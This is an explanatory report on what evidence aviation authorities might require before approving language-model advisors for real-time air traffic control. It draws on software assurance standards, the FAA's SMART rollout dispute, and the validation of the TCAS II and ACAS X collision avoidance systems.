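# Certifying fallible language model advisors for real-time safety-critical operations

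## What is a language model advisor, and where could it enter a control loop?

A language model advisor is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to recommend an action to a person, who decides whether to take it. In air traffic control, the recommendation might be a turn or a change of altitude for one of two aircraft whose paths are about to cross. In medicine, it might be a drug dose. Some recommendations will be wrong, and the person may have a minute or less to notice.

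Aviation authorities already approve software that advises controllers and pilots. Much of it follows fixed rules that engineers can trace to written requirements, and some of it uses probabilities. A language model fits neither pattern well, so it is unclear what evidence an authority should ask for before anyone uses one in real time. Air traffic control is a good place to look for an answer because researchers there have spent decades measuring how alerts, false alarms and workload affect people.

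### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Training sets the numbers. The network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate well or that pass a program's checks.

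The picking step is usually a random draw, which is why the same question can get two different answers. Suppose the model has reached "turn the eastbound aircraft" and gives "left" a raw score two points higher than "right". The standard formula gives each token a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At *T* = 1, and ignoring all other words, "left" gets 88% and "right" 12%, so about one run in eight recommends the opposite turn. At *T* = 0.5 it is about one run in 56. As *T* approaches zero the program always takes the top-scoring token and the variation mostly goes away. (Mostly, because servers handle many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds up its numbers. The rounding differences are tiny, but now and then they swap two tokens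 with nearly equal scores, and everything after the swap can come out differently.)

Setting the temperature to zero makes a language model's output more repeatable, which is useful, but the output can still be wrong. If the top-scoring word is wrong, the model picks it every time. The model also isn't a deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input *by rules that someone can trace to written requirements*. With the random draw switched off, it nearly always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can trace that output to written requirements. For example, replacing "the eastbound aircraft" with the flight's callsign shifts all the scores by amounts that nobody could predict from a requirements document.

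A language model's fluent answer may be false because its basic training rewards likely text. True statements are often likely, so models are often right. But where the training text was thin, or where the answer depends on something outside the text, a plausible invention, usually called a hallucination, can score as high as the fact. A sentence giving an aircraft's altitude as 34,000 feet has the same grammar and confident tone if the aircraft is really at 33,000, and nothing in the token-by-token procedure compares the sentence with the radar. A colleague who is guessing will often sound unsure, but generated text has no dependable sign of guessing.

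Engineers can add the missing comparison by putting live radar data into the model's input or by letting the model call an ordinary program that computes trajectories. Either should remove many of the inventions. The model can still misread the data, call the wrong program, give it the wrong numbers or misreport the result, and engineers can find out how often this happens only by measuring it on air traffic tasks. Many current models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which tends to improve accuracy but takes time that is scarce in this setting.

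### One controller, two aircraft and a radio

A control loop is the repeated cycle of observing a process, deciding, acting and observing the result. In air traffic control, a controller might be watching two airliners at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles, each flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. Radar control rules at that height typically require aircraft to stay either five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller sees from the radar display that the two will reach the crossing point at about the same time. She decides on a solution, for example that one should climb 1,000 feet, and gives the instruction by radio. The pilot reads it back, she listens for mistakes, and she checks the next few radar updates to see whether the aircraft is climbing. She may be repeating this cycle for a dozen other flights at the same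 time, all on a shared frequency where only one person can usefully talk at once.

An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute needs 40 seconds to gain 1,000 feet. If the transmission, the readback and the crew's response take another 20 seconds, the controller has to start speaking a minute before the two aircraft would come within five miles of each other. A turn is no quicker, because turning 30 degrees off course moves the aircraft four miles sideways in the first minute after the turn.

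Suppose a recommendation to climb appears on her screen two minutes before the aircraft would lose their required separation. Her time budget, the time from when the advice appears to the last moment when acting on it still helps, is one minute. A later climb might still prevent a collision, but not the loss of separation. In that minute she must notice the advice, read it, decide whether to believe it, and check that the climb won't put the aircraft in the path of a third. If the hazard instead appeared on the radar at the two-minute mark and the model took 15 seconds to compose its answer, she would have 45 seconds.

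### Layers of conflict management

Air traffic management deals with potential conflicts in layers, each with a shorter look-ahead than the one before, so that not everything is left to that last minute. The time budget in each layer is somewhat less than its look-ahead because the maneuver takes time.

| Layer | Look-ahead | Who acts | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours, sometimes days | Traffic managers, together with airlines | Delay and fuel; at worst, more aircraft in one sector than its controllers can handle |
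| Medium-term conflict detection | About 20 minutes | The controller, often the planner in a team of two | A needless reroute, or a conflict that someone must solve later with less room |
| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes | The controller who is talking to the aircraft | Loss of the required separation; a hasty turn can also create a second conflict |
| Collision avoidance in the cockpit | Under a minute | The pilots | Possibly a collision |

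Flow planning compares the traffic airlines plan to fly with the capacity of airports and sectors, and holds flights on the ground or reroutes them where traffic would exceed capacity. Medium-term detection projects flight plans and radar tracks forward and flags pairs of aircraft that look likely to come too close. At the speed in the example, an aircraft flies 160 nautical miles in twenty minutes. Wind or a changed clearance can make the forecast wrong over that distance, so some flagged pairs would have passed safely anyway.

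The short-term alert is cruder and more urgent. It extends the current tracks by about two minutes and highlights the two aircraft on the controller's screen, normally without suggesting what to do. An alert, in this sense, is a signal that a hazard may be developing, with or without a recommended action. The cockpit system does recommend an action. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, and when it calculates that a collision could be well under a minute away, it gives a spoken command to climb or descend. It coordinates this command with the other aircraft so that the two go in opposite directions.

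Pilots must follow that command even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, because of an accident over Überlingen, in southern Germany. On 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging there and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system issued a command to climb. The crew kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed their system's command to descend. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

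The harm a mistake from any new source of advice can do depends on how many layers are left to catch it. The same wrong sentence is a nuisance in flow planning but a grave danger when only two minutes remain. Layers can also interfere with each other, so an advisor that prompts a controller to issue a late instruction contradicting a cockpit command could be worse than no advisor.

### Four things a model could do in the loop

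The phrase "AI in air traffic control" runs together jobs that have little in common from a safety point of view.

The mildest use is retrieving information. A controller asks for the procedure for an aircraft that has lost its radio, or for the runway length at a diversion airport, and the model finds it. The typical error is a wrong or outdated procedure in convincing language. The controller can check the answer if the system displays the original passage next to it and there is time to read.

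A model can also interpret speech, turning radio traffic into text and comparing the pilot's readback with the controller's instruction. The typical error is one wrong number, such as 33,000 feet for 35,000. It can cause harm unnoticed, because any other software that uses the transcript inherits the mistake without anyone having checked it.

A model could also give warnings. It could then make two kinds of error: missing a hazard, or raising a false alarm (an alert when no hazard would have developed). For a given quality of prediction, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. But the controller can check a warning fairly directly by looking at the two aircraft it concerns.

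Recommending an action is the hardest of the four roles and requires the most checking. It is also the only one that makes a system an advisor in the strict sense. Even if the hazard is real, the recommended heading may be wrong because of a third aircraft, a thunderstorm or a closed military area. To check the heading, the controller has to compare it with everything else in the sector, which is most of the work of finding a solution herself. Recommendations are most valuable when she has the least time to do this.

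Real products would combine these roles. For example, a system might transcribe a pilot's request, look up the relevant restriction and then recommend a clearance. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the whole chain is right about 97% of the time. Approval of a model "for air traffic control" would also mean very little, because an authority has to know which role the model plays, in which layer, and with how many seconds to spare.

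### What certification is, and who grants it

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that evidence shows a system is safe enough for a stated use. An aircraft manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, and has to show that the design meets the published requirements. The same authorities approve cockpit equipment such as the collision avoidance system. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the assurance level and the more rigorous the development work they expect.

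Approval is more complicated for ground systems and often goes by another name, but this report still counts it as certification. In Europe, the organization that provides air traffic control assesses the safety of changes to its systems, under the oversight of a national or European authority. Under rules adopted in 2023, EASA also certifies the ground equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. In the United States, the FAA runs the air traffic control service itself. Its operating arm, the Air Traffic Organization, assesses the risk of its own new systems, and another office in the agency supervises it. The FAA therefore buys, uses and approves its own ground systems, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator.

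That makes the written record very important, and two items in it matter for what follows. A Safety Risk Management Document records the hazards a change could bring, the measures against them, and the officials who accepted the remaining risk. An In-Service Decision is the formal approval to put a system into operational use.

### SMART, and the dispute over its evidence

AI advice has already entered American air traffic management, in the layer with the longest time budget. On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced a contract with the startup Air Space Intelligence for two connected pieces of software. According to the FAA's press release, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), one will be the new technical backbone of the agency's national command center, balancing traffic demand against capacity. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), is an enhancement within the first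 and is to coordinate schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million.

SMART plans traffic flow and does not separate aircraft. Public descriptions can mislead because they credit it with finding "potential conflicts before they occur", and in air traffic control a conflict usually means two aircraft about to come too close. In the FAA's release, the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, uses the word more loosely, for the thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. There is also no good reason to call SMART a language model. The release describes software that analyzes schedules, weather and capacity to predict traffic, and Shepardson calls the method predictive analytics, which is forecasting from data.

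Limited use of the tool began on 21 September 2026 around the three main Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. It draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, so that staff can consider changes hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send a scheduling proposal to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes it to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on it (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). If they do, controllers simply see a somewhat different set of flights on their screens.

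An advisor's errors are easier to tolerate at this planning stage, but they still carry risk. A plan that sends too many flights through one sector gives the controllers there more control loops to run at once.

On 9 October, 25 lawmakers wrote to Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy to ask for a pause, and the press reported the letter on 13 October. The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no efforts to train safety staff on the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. Representative Don Beyer signed the letter, although he had said a week earlier that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

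Much of the letter reads like a list of what an approval file should contain. It asks whether the FAA made an In-Service Decision, and whether anyone completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document. It asks which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA validated their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data, or during an outage. It also asks how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give a recommendation, whether they can override one that their managers have already accepted, and whether anyone records it when they do.

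In a second letter, dated 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, for an audit. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes the letter's concern that the AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information". People usually raise that concern about language models, but the FAA had not yet answered the question of which models SMART uses, so the lawmakers could hardly tell whether it applied.

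The government's answer was mainly about who is in charge. Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers will always control the airspace. In an emailed reply, which Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* relays from another outlet, the FAA said it was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the program, and that local leaders consider each proposal that reaches them. These statements bear on how much harm a bad recommendation could do, but they don't show how often the recommendations are bad. Leaving the final decision to humans is a safeguard only to the extent that they catch the bad ones. The lawmakers' letter cites research on over-reliance, which means checking advice less than its error rate warrants, and notes that overwork makes it more likely.

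On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use, but the announcement came on day 50. By the FAA's count, 180 flights had taken a different route with the tool's help, and on average each one arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the agency did not address the questions about testing and training. The 180 flights come to fewer than four a day, far too few to reveal a rare harmful recommendation. The reported figures also cover only benefits, and leave out how many proposals managers rejected, or accepted and regretted.

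Three days later, a telecommunications failure at the FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The agency ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. The available accounts give no reason to doubt this. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again about the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They said they still had no substantive evidence of validation, and asked the FAA to explain by 30 November what data it had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control running if the platform failed. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation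 tool*.

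## How are fixed-rule and probabilistic advisory tools approved?

Tools that already advise pilots and controllers have plenty of the kind of validation evidence that lawmakers wanted when they wrote to the FAA about SMART. Some of it shows that the software meets its requirements, and some shows that its advice does more good than harm in realistic traffic. Authorities approve fixed-rule tools mostly on the first kind of evidence, but a tool that computes its advice from probabilities also needs strong evidence of the second kind. ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for airliners, is the clearest case of such a tool winning acceptance.

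### From a hazard to an assurance level

Approval starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work with pilots or controllers to list the ways a function can fail and what each failure would lead to. A conflict alert, for example, might miss a conflict, warn too late, name the wrong aircraft or give many false alarms. Hidden failures usually rank as worse than visible ones, because controllers can compensate by taking on less traffic only if they know the alert has stopped working.

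Each failure then gets a severity class, which determines how often it may happen and how rigorously the developers must work. The rates below are typical for large aircraft. DO-178C is the software standard for aircraft, and DO-278A is the standard for ground systems. The ground levels come from a listing by Rapita Systems, which makes software testing tools. The listing gives no severity class for AL5.

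| Severity class | Typical effect of the failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Airborne level (DO-178C) | Ground level (DO-278A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | One in a billion | A | AL1 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people may die | One in 10 million | B | AL2 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew | One in 100,000 | C | AL3 |
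| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | One in 1,000 | D | AL4 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | AL6 |

The strictest figure comes from rough arithmetic. In the accident record that regulators started from, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. Air traffic control providers set their own rates for ground systems, where one failure can affect every aircraft in a sector.

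Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets its reliability target. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because programs don't wear out, and two computers running the same program will both fail on an input that triggers a bug. Testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours either, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

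The standards specify how rigorously software must be developed, rather than requiring a measured failure rate. The required level of rigor is called the assurance level. Nobody can convert an assurance level into an error rate. The approach rests on the judgment, supported by decades of good experience, that careful development leaves few dangerous bugs.

### What the developers have to show

The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. It sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. Most concern traceable requirements, reviews and tests.

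Traceability means linking every system requirement to detailed software requirements, and each of those to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must also work backward. If nobody can trace a line of code to a requirement, the developers must explain it or remove it, because it might do something nobody asked for. Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

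Developers write the tests from the requirements, and a coverage analysis then shows which parts of the code the tests missed. Suppose a rule raises an alert if the predicted horizontal distance is under five miles *and* the predicted vertical distance is under 800 feet. At level C the tests must run every statement, and a single case with two close aircraft may do that. Level B also needs a case in which the alert stays off. Level A needs three cases to show that each condition makes a difference by itself: both conditions true, only the horizontal one false, and only the vertical one false. If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the code could pass at levels C and B if the aircraft in the case without an alert were far apart both horizontally and vertically, but the level A tests would expose the mistake.

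DO-278A, or ED-109A in Europe, applies this to ground systems, and Rapita describes it as almost identical to DO-178C. DO-278A adds guidance on commercial off-the-shelf software, which is common on the ground and whose makers seldom share their development records. Anyone who buys access to a language model from an AI company has the same problem.

### The safety case for a ground system

An assurance level covers the software, but the organization that puts it into service needs a wider argument, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulation 2017/373, which covers Europe's air traffic service providers, requires a similar argument whenever a provider changes its system. The provider must set and justify safety criteria for the change, and argue in writing that the system will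 meet them and continue to meet them.

For a new conflict alert, the developer's DO-278A records would support only one branch of the argument. The provider also has to argue that the settings suit the local traffic, that controllers know what to do when the alert sounds, and that they can cope when it fails. The same code may therefore need a new argument at another control center. The argument can also continue after a system enters service, as it did for cockpit collision avoidance in the *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic.

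Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, find a weakness in the hazard analysis behind these approvals. ARP4761, the standard method for aircraft, relies on tools such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failed components. These tools handle human performance and procedures badly. For example, an alert might draw a busy controller's attention away from a worse problem even though every component is working. Lanzi and colleagues argue that an AI component's effect on safety depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it, so safety isn't a built-in property of the component.

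### Correct code, useless alert

Software evidence does not rule out unnecessary alerts from short-term conflict alert, which looks about two minutes ahead. Suppose an airliner is climbing through 32,500 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, with a clearance to stop at 34,000. Another is flying level at 35,000, and their paths cross in 75 seconds. The tool extends the climb in a straight line, which puts both aircraft at 35,000 feet when their paths cross, so the alert goes off. But the climbing aircraft levels off after 45 seconds and passes 1,000 feet below the other.

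An alerting tool can meet its requirements and pass every test, yet still give the controller a nuisance alert, which is correct by the tool's rules but useless to the controller. An alert can also come late without any fault in the code. Suppose two aircraft are flying side by side, six miles apart at 480 knots, when one turns 30 degrees toward the other. There is no conflict to report before the turn, and about 15 seconds after it the aircraft are within five miles of each other.

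Modern transponders transmit the altitude that the pilots have selected on the autopilot, and adding it to the alert's rule would remove the false climb to 35,000 feet. Maastricht's control center lists this among the changes affecting close encounters and considers the alert more reliable than it used to be, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). But if an aircraft overshoots the selected altitude, the new rule will produce a later alert than the old one. Only tests on real or realistic traffic, not code coverage, can show whether reducing false alerts justifies that delay.

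### TCAS II and the case its rules missed

TCAS II, the cockpit system involved in the Überlingen accident, shows the same gap with more at stake because it recommends a maneuver. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the software extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time to the closest approach and the distance at that point. If both are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, each with a pilot who reacts after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. Many special rules handle sensor errors, pilots who respond late and several intruders at once.

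The resulting command, called a resolution advisory, nominally comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. Pilots have no time to check it, so all the assurance has to come from work done before the flight.

At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending, and reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb could have prevented the collision, but the software's rules did not allow it. The code correctly implemented requirements that had missed this case. EUROCONTROL reports that the risk from this weakness exceeded the rate that Europe tolerates for catastrophic events caused by equipment. Version 7.1 of the software monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advisory and can reverse the advisory in time.

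The rules also produce many nuisance alerts. In more than four years of American monitoring data, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that 51% of resolution advisories came from aircraft flying by sight and deliberately spaced 500 feet apart vertically. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts came from normal procedures with no risk of collision. Engineers could add more exceptions, but each one makes the rules harder to understand and change.

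### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a calculation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which also helped develop TCAS, pioneered the method for the FAA. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

Every second the system measures the distance and direction of nearby aircraft from their transponder replies. It also receives the satellite-based positions that many of them broadcast. These measurements contain errors, so the system keeps a set of possible positions and speeds with a probability for each. It might assign a 70% chance that an intruder is 200 feet above and a 30% chance that it is 100 feet above. Bad data could still distort the estimate. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), from the UN aviation agency ICAO, therefore lets broadcast positions influence a resolution advisory only after the system has checked them against transponder replies.

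The designers describe the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each state combines the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time left, among other things, and there may be as many as 10 million states. The actions are to give one of the possible advisories or none. The probabilities allow for pilots who react late and for aircraft that maneuver unexpectedly.

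A cost function then assigns a cost to each bad outcome. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very high cost. An alert has a small cost, with extra costs for reversing an advisory or requiring a steeper climb. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

In a simplified version, a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. Suppose the chance of a near collision is 0.02 without an alert and 0.002 with one. The expected penalty is 0.02 for staying silent and 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 for alerting, so the system should alert. In a milder situation, an alert would cut the chance from 0.01 to 0.001. The expected penalty is then 0.01 for staying silent and 0.011 for alerting, so the system should stay silent, even though an alert would make a near collision ten times less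 likely. By choosing these penalties, the designers decide that preventing one near collision is worth up to 100 alerts. If they doubled the penalty for an alert to 0.02, the system would stay silent in the first situation too, because the expected penalty for alerting would be 0.022, compared with 0.02 for silence.

The system can also wait before alerting. Suppose that in the first situation one more second of tracking will reveal which of two equally likely cases is true. Either the aircraft will miss each other anyway, or the chance of a near collision is 0.04 and an alert after the wait would cut it to 0.005. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.0075, compared with 0.012 for an immediate alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this behavior in their optimized logic. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may be best to wait and see which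 ends up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

To put a price on waiting, the computer needs to know the costs of the states that might come next. Dynamic programming supplies them by starting at the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known, and working backward one step at a time. The cost of action *a* in state *s* is

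*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*),

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the cost of the best action available there. The sum runs over all possible next states. An ordinary desktop computer in 2012 needed about ten minutes for the whole calculation, and the result was a table of about 300 megabytes.

In flight, the system only has to look up the costs in the table, average them over the states the aircraft might be in, and pick the action with the lowest average. If the two situations in the simplified example were equally likely, the average cost would be 0.015 for silence and 0.0115 for an alert, so the system would alert. The same measurements, processed from the same starting point, always lead to the same advice. ACAS X is a probabilistic tool because it calculates its advice from probabilities,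 but it has no step like a language model's random sampling.

The table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. In a teaching version, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The optimized logic then gave no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because under that assumption an alert would have been useless. Real pilots sometimes react faster, so the actual system uses a wide range of delays. A correctly optimized table can still give dangerous advice if its model is wrong, so someone has to look for cases like this.

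### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

Near collisions are too rare to wait for, so the designers simulated them. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS, simulated particular procedures such as approaches to parallel runways, and generated artificial encounters from a statistical model of the airspace. They also ran stress tests, which use deliberately difficult encounters, so the failure rate doesn't indicate the risk in ordinary airspace. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), describing a stress test of TCAS, expects failures in some encounters and aims to understand why they happen.

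The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number in the same encounters without it. A ratio of 5% means one near collision with the system for every twenty without it. Engineers divide the near collisions that still happen into unresolved ones, which the system failed to prevent, and induced ones, which its advice caused. This distinction matters for any advisor because a good average can hide harm to people who would have been safe without its advice.

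In each round of tuning ACAS X, experts examined the simulated encounters, engineers changed the logic, and the simulations ran again. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported results after six rounds, and EUROCONTROL later tested the standardized system on European traffic.

| Source | Collision risk compared with TCAS | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Risk ratio of 4.8% against 9.0% | 40% fewer |
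| EUROCONTROL | Risk ratio of 3.7% to 4.2% against about 4.9% | About 60% fewer |

(The ratios in the 2012 article imply a cut of 46%. Its text gives 47% in one place and 54% in another, and the larger figure seems to be the share of risk that remained.)

The safety improvement is much smaller in the European test, at 16% to 24%. The studies used different versions of the system and different encounters, so the smaller figure doesn't show that the system got worse. A risk ratio depends heavily on the test. In a simulation of 500,000 American encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) measured a ratio of just 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1, but that was for pairs in which both aircraft had TCAS and both responded. EUROCONTROL's 4.9% also covers intruders without a collision avoidance system. A developer who can choose the encounters therefore has a lot of influence over the score.

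### What EUROCONTROL's validation involved

EUROCONTROL's report is a useful model of evidence for a probabilistic tool, partly because it includes evidence against the system. EUROCONTROL staff started with over 12 million flight hours of radar data from six air traffic control providers. They built a statistical model from 22,876 close encounters in those data and used it to generate nine million artificial encounters, representing about 30 billion flight hours. They removed the effect of TCAS from any recorded flight path it had altered, because otherwise the model would have included the help they wanted to measure.

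Without collision avoidance, the simulated traffic produced 3,835 near collisions. The published ratios imply that about 190 would remain with TCAS and 140 to 160 with ACAS Xa. If one of the two pilots ignored the advisory, ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS grew to about 47%.

The team then looked for ways in which ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS, and found several. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS did slightly better when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa produced more altitude deviations of over 300 feet, which could bring an aircraft closer to a third one. In 104 encounters, it failed to give a preliminary warning at least five seconds before its resolution advisory, compared with 71 for TCAS. It issued a resolution advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS.

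European experts' 2015 acceptance criteria suggested an alert rate of at least 95% for very close encounters, listed among the requirements that the system must absolutely satisfy. The system missed this threshold, but EUROCONTROL still recommended acceptance. It reasoned that the aircraft in the cases without alerts were closing very slowly, that the safety simulations showed no harm from these cases, and that having fewer alerts was part of the benefit. (Too many false alerts may lead pilots to ignore real ones.) It also noted that the criteria were meant to guide development and didn't specifically address deployment. The reasoning seems sound, but it shows that even a tool with an explicit cost function and millions of test cases needs human judgment at the end, which others can dispute here because the missed threshold was published.

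The encounter model has limits too. The older European models used data from before 2007, and airliners have since begun to fly higher and at more varied speeds. EUROCONTROL therefore built a new model, which will also become outdated. Encounters with three or more aircraft were too rare in the recordings to model reliably, so the team used American simulations instead.

There is also less evidence for the software that tracks other aircraft. The advice logic was tested over the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the tracking software over only tens of thousands. Careful validation had missed two recent tracking bugs in TCAS equipment, which took more than a year to find and fix. EUROCONTROL asked for monitoring throughout the system's operational life.

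### Flight trials and formal verification

Flight trials test whether the real equipment behaves as it did in simulation. They can't measure a risk ratio, because a few dozen staged encounters provide almost no evidence about events this rare. Kochenderfer and colleagues described the first ACAS X trial, planned for 2013, in which an FAA test aircraft with a prototype unit would fly preset encounters against other aircraft, some with TCAS and some without. The trial would also test whether the software ran properly on existing hardware and whether crews found the advisories acceptable.

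Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case within a model instead of a sample. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied a probabilistic form of it, which calculates the chance of a bad outcome over all possible paths in a model. The researchers chose their tasks with the ACAS X team to complement simulation. Other researchers identified the positions from which an advisory is certain to prevent a collision if the aircraft move as the model allows, and compared the results with the advice in the table. This kind of method can find a bad state that millions of random encounters might never reach. The guarantee applies only within the model, so it does not cover a pilot who responds later than the model allows.

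### From accepted logic to an approved unit

ICAO adopted ACAS X in March 2022 as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1, citing simulations in which it made near collisions about 20% less likely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed airliners in European airspace to carry either system.

Once the logic is accepted, each manufacturer still has to show that its own unit implements it correctly. The technical standard, EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) in its current edition, publishes the algorithms, which helps manufacturers do this. EUROCONTROL wrote two versions of the logic in different programming languages for its simulations, and both passed the standard's tests. Conventional software assurance applies at this stage because engineers can trace and test the requirements of a program that reads a table. Acceptance of the logic and approval of a unit can be far apart.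 According to an undated FAA presentation, the agency's equipment standard for ACAS Xa had been in effect since February 2020, but nobody had yet received or applied for an approval under it.

### What carries over to a language model

Thorough code testing is not enough to show that ACAS X gives good advice. The code that reads its table is simple, and a small set of tests could run every line without showing whether any entry in the table is sensible. Code testing provides even less evidence about a language model's advice. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and almost any question exercises nearly all of it, so a supplier could develop that program to level A and still have no evidence about whether the advice is good.

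ACAS X made up for this with a table that people could examine and traffic simulations they had reason to trust. An engineer can pull out every state in which the table recommends a climb with ten seconds left, and see how the table scored each alternative. A language model's weights don't correspond to situations in this way. It also has far more possible inputs. A message of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^1000 forms, compared with about 10 million states in the ACAS X model. Most of those messages are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to list.

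Simulation transfers better to language models, which can go through millions of artificial encounters given enough computing time. But EUROCONTROL's encounters last about 70 seconds and involve two aircraft, whereas advice to a controller can affect a whole sector for many minutes. A suitable simulation would need to include weather, airspace restrictions, radio exchanges and the controller's other flights. Recorded traffic also includes the effects of controllers' instructions. To test different advice, researchers would have to estimate how the traffic would have developed without them, which is much harder than removing a few seconds of TCAS maneuvers.

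| Basis of approval | In ACAS X | In a language model advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Severity classes and a safety case | Both apply | Carry over, because they start from the harm that bad advice could do |
| Traceable requirements and code coverage | Cover the program that reads the table | Carry over to the program that runs the network, but not to the advice |
| Frozen policy | One fixed table for each version | Carries over if the supplier provides a fixed copy of the model and its settings, and every update goes through the tests again |
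| Inspectable policy | Each entry gives the cost of an action in a known state | Doesn't carry over; nobody can read the advice for a given situation from the model's numbers |
| Small, defined input space | About 10 million states, with checks on incoming data | Doesn't carry over to free text; a fixed input form would narrow the gap |
| Explicit cost function | People choose and can debate the cost of an alert or a near collision | Doesn't carry over; training rewards likely text and well-rated answers, with no stated price for a near collision |
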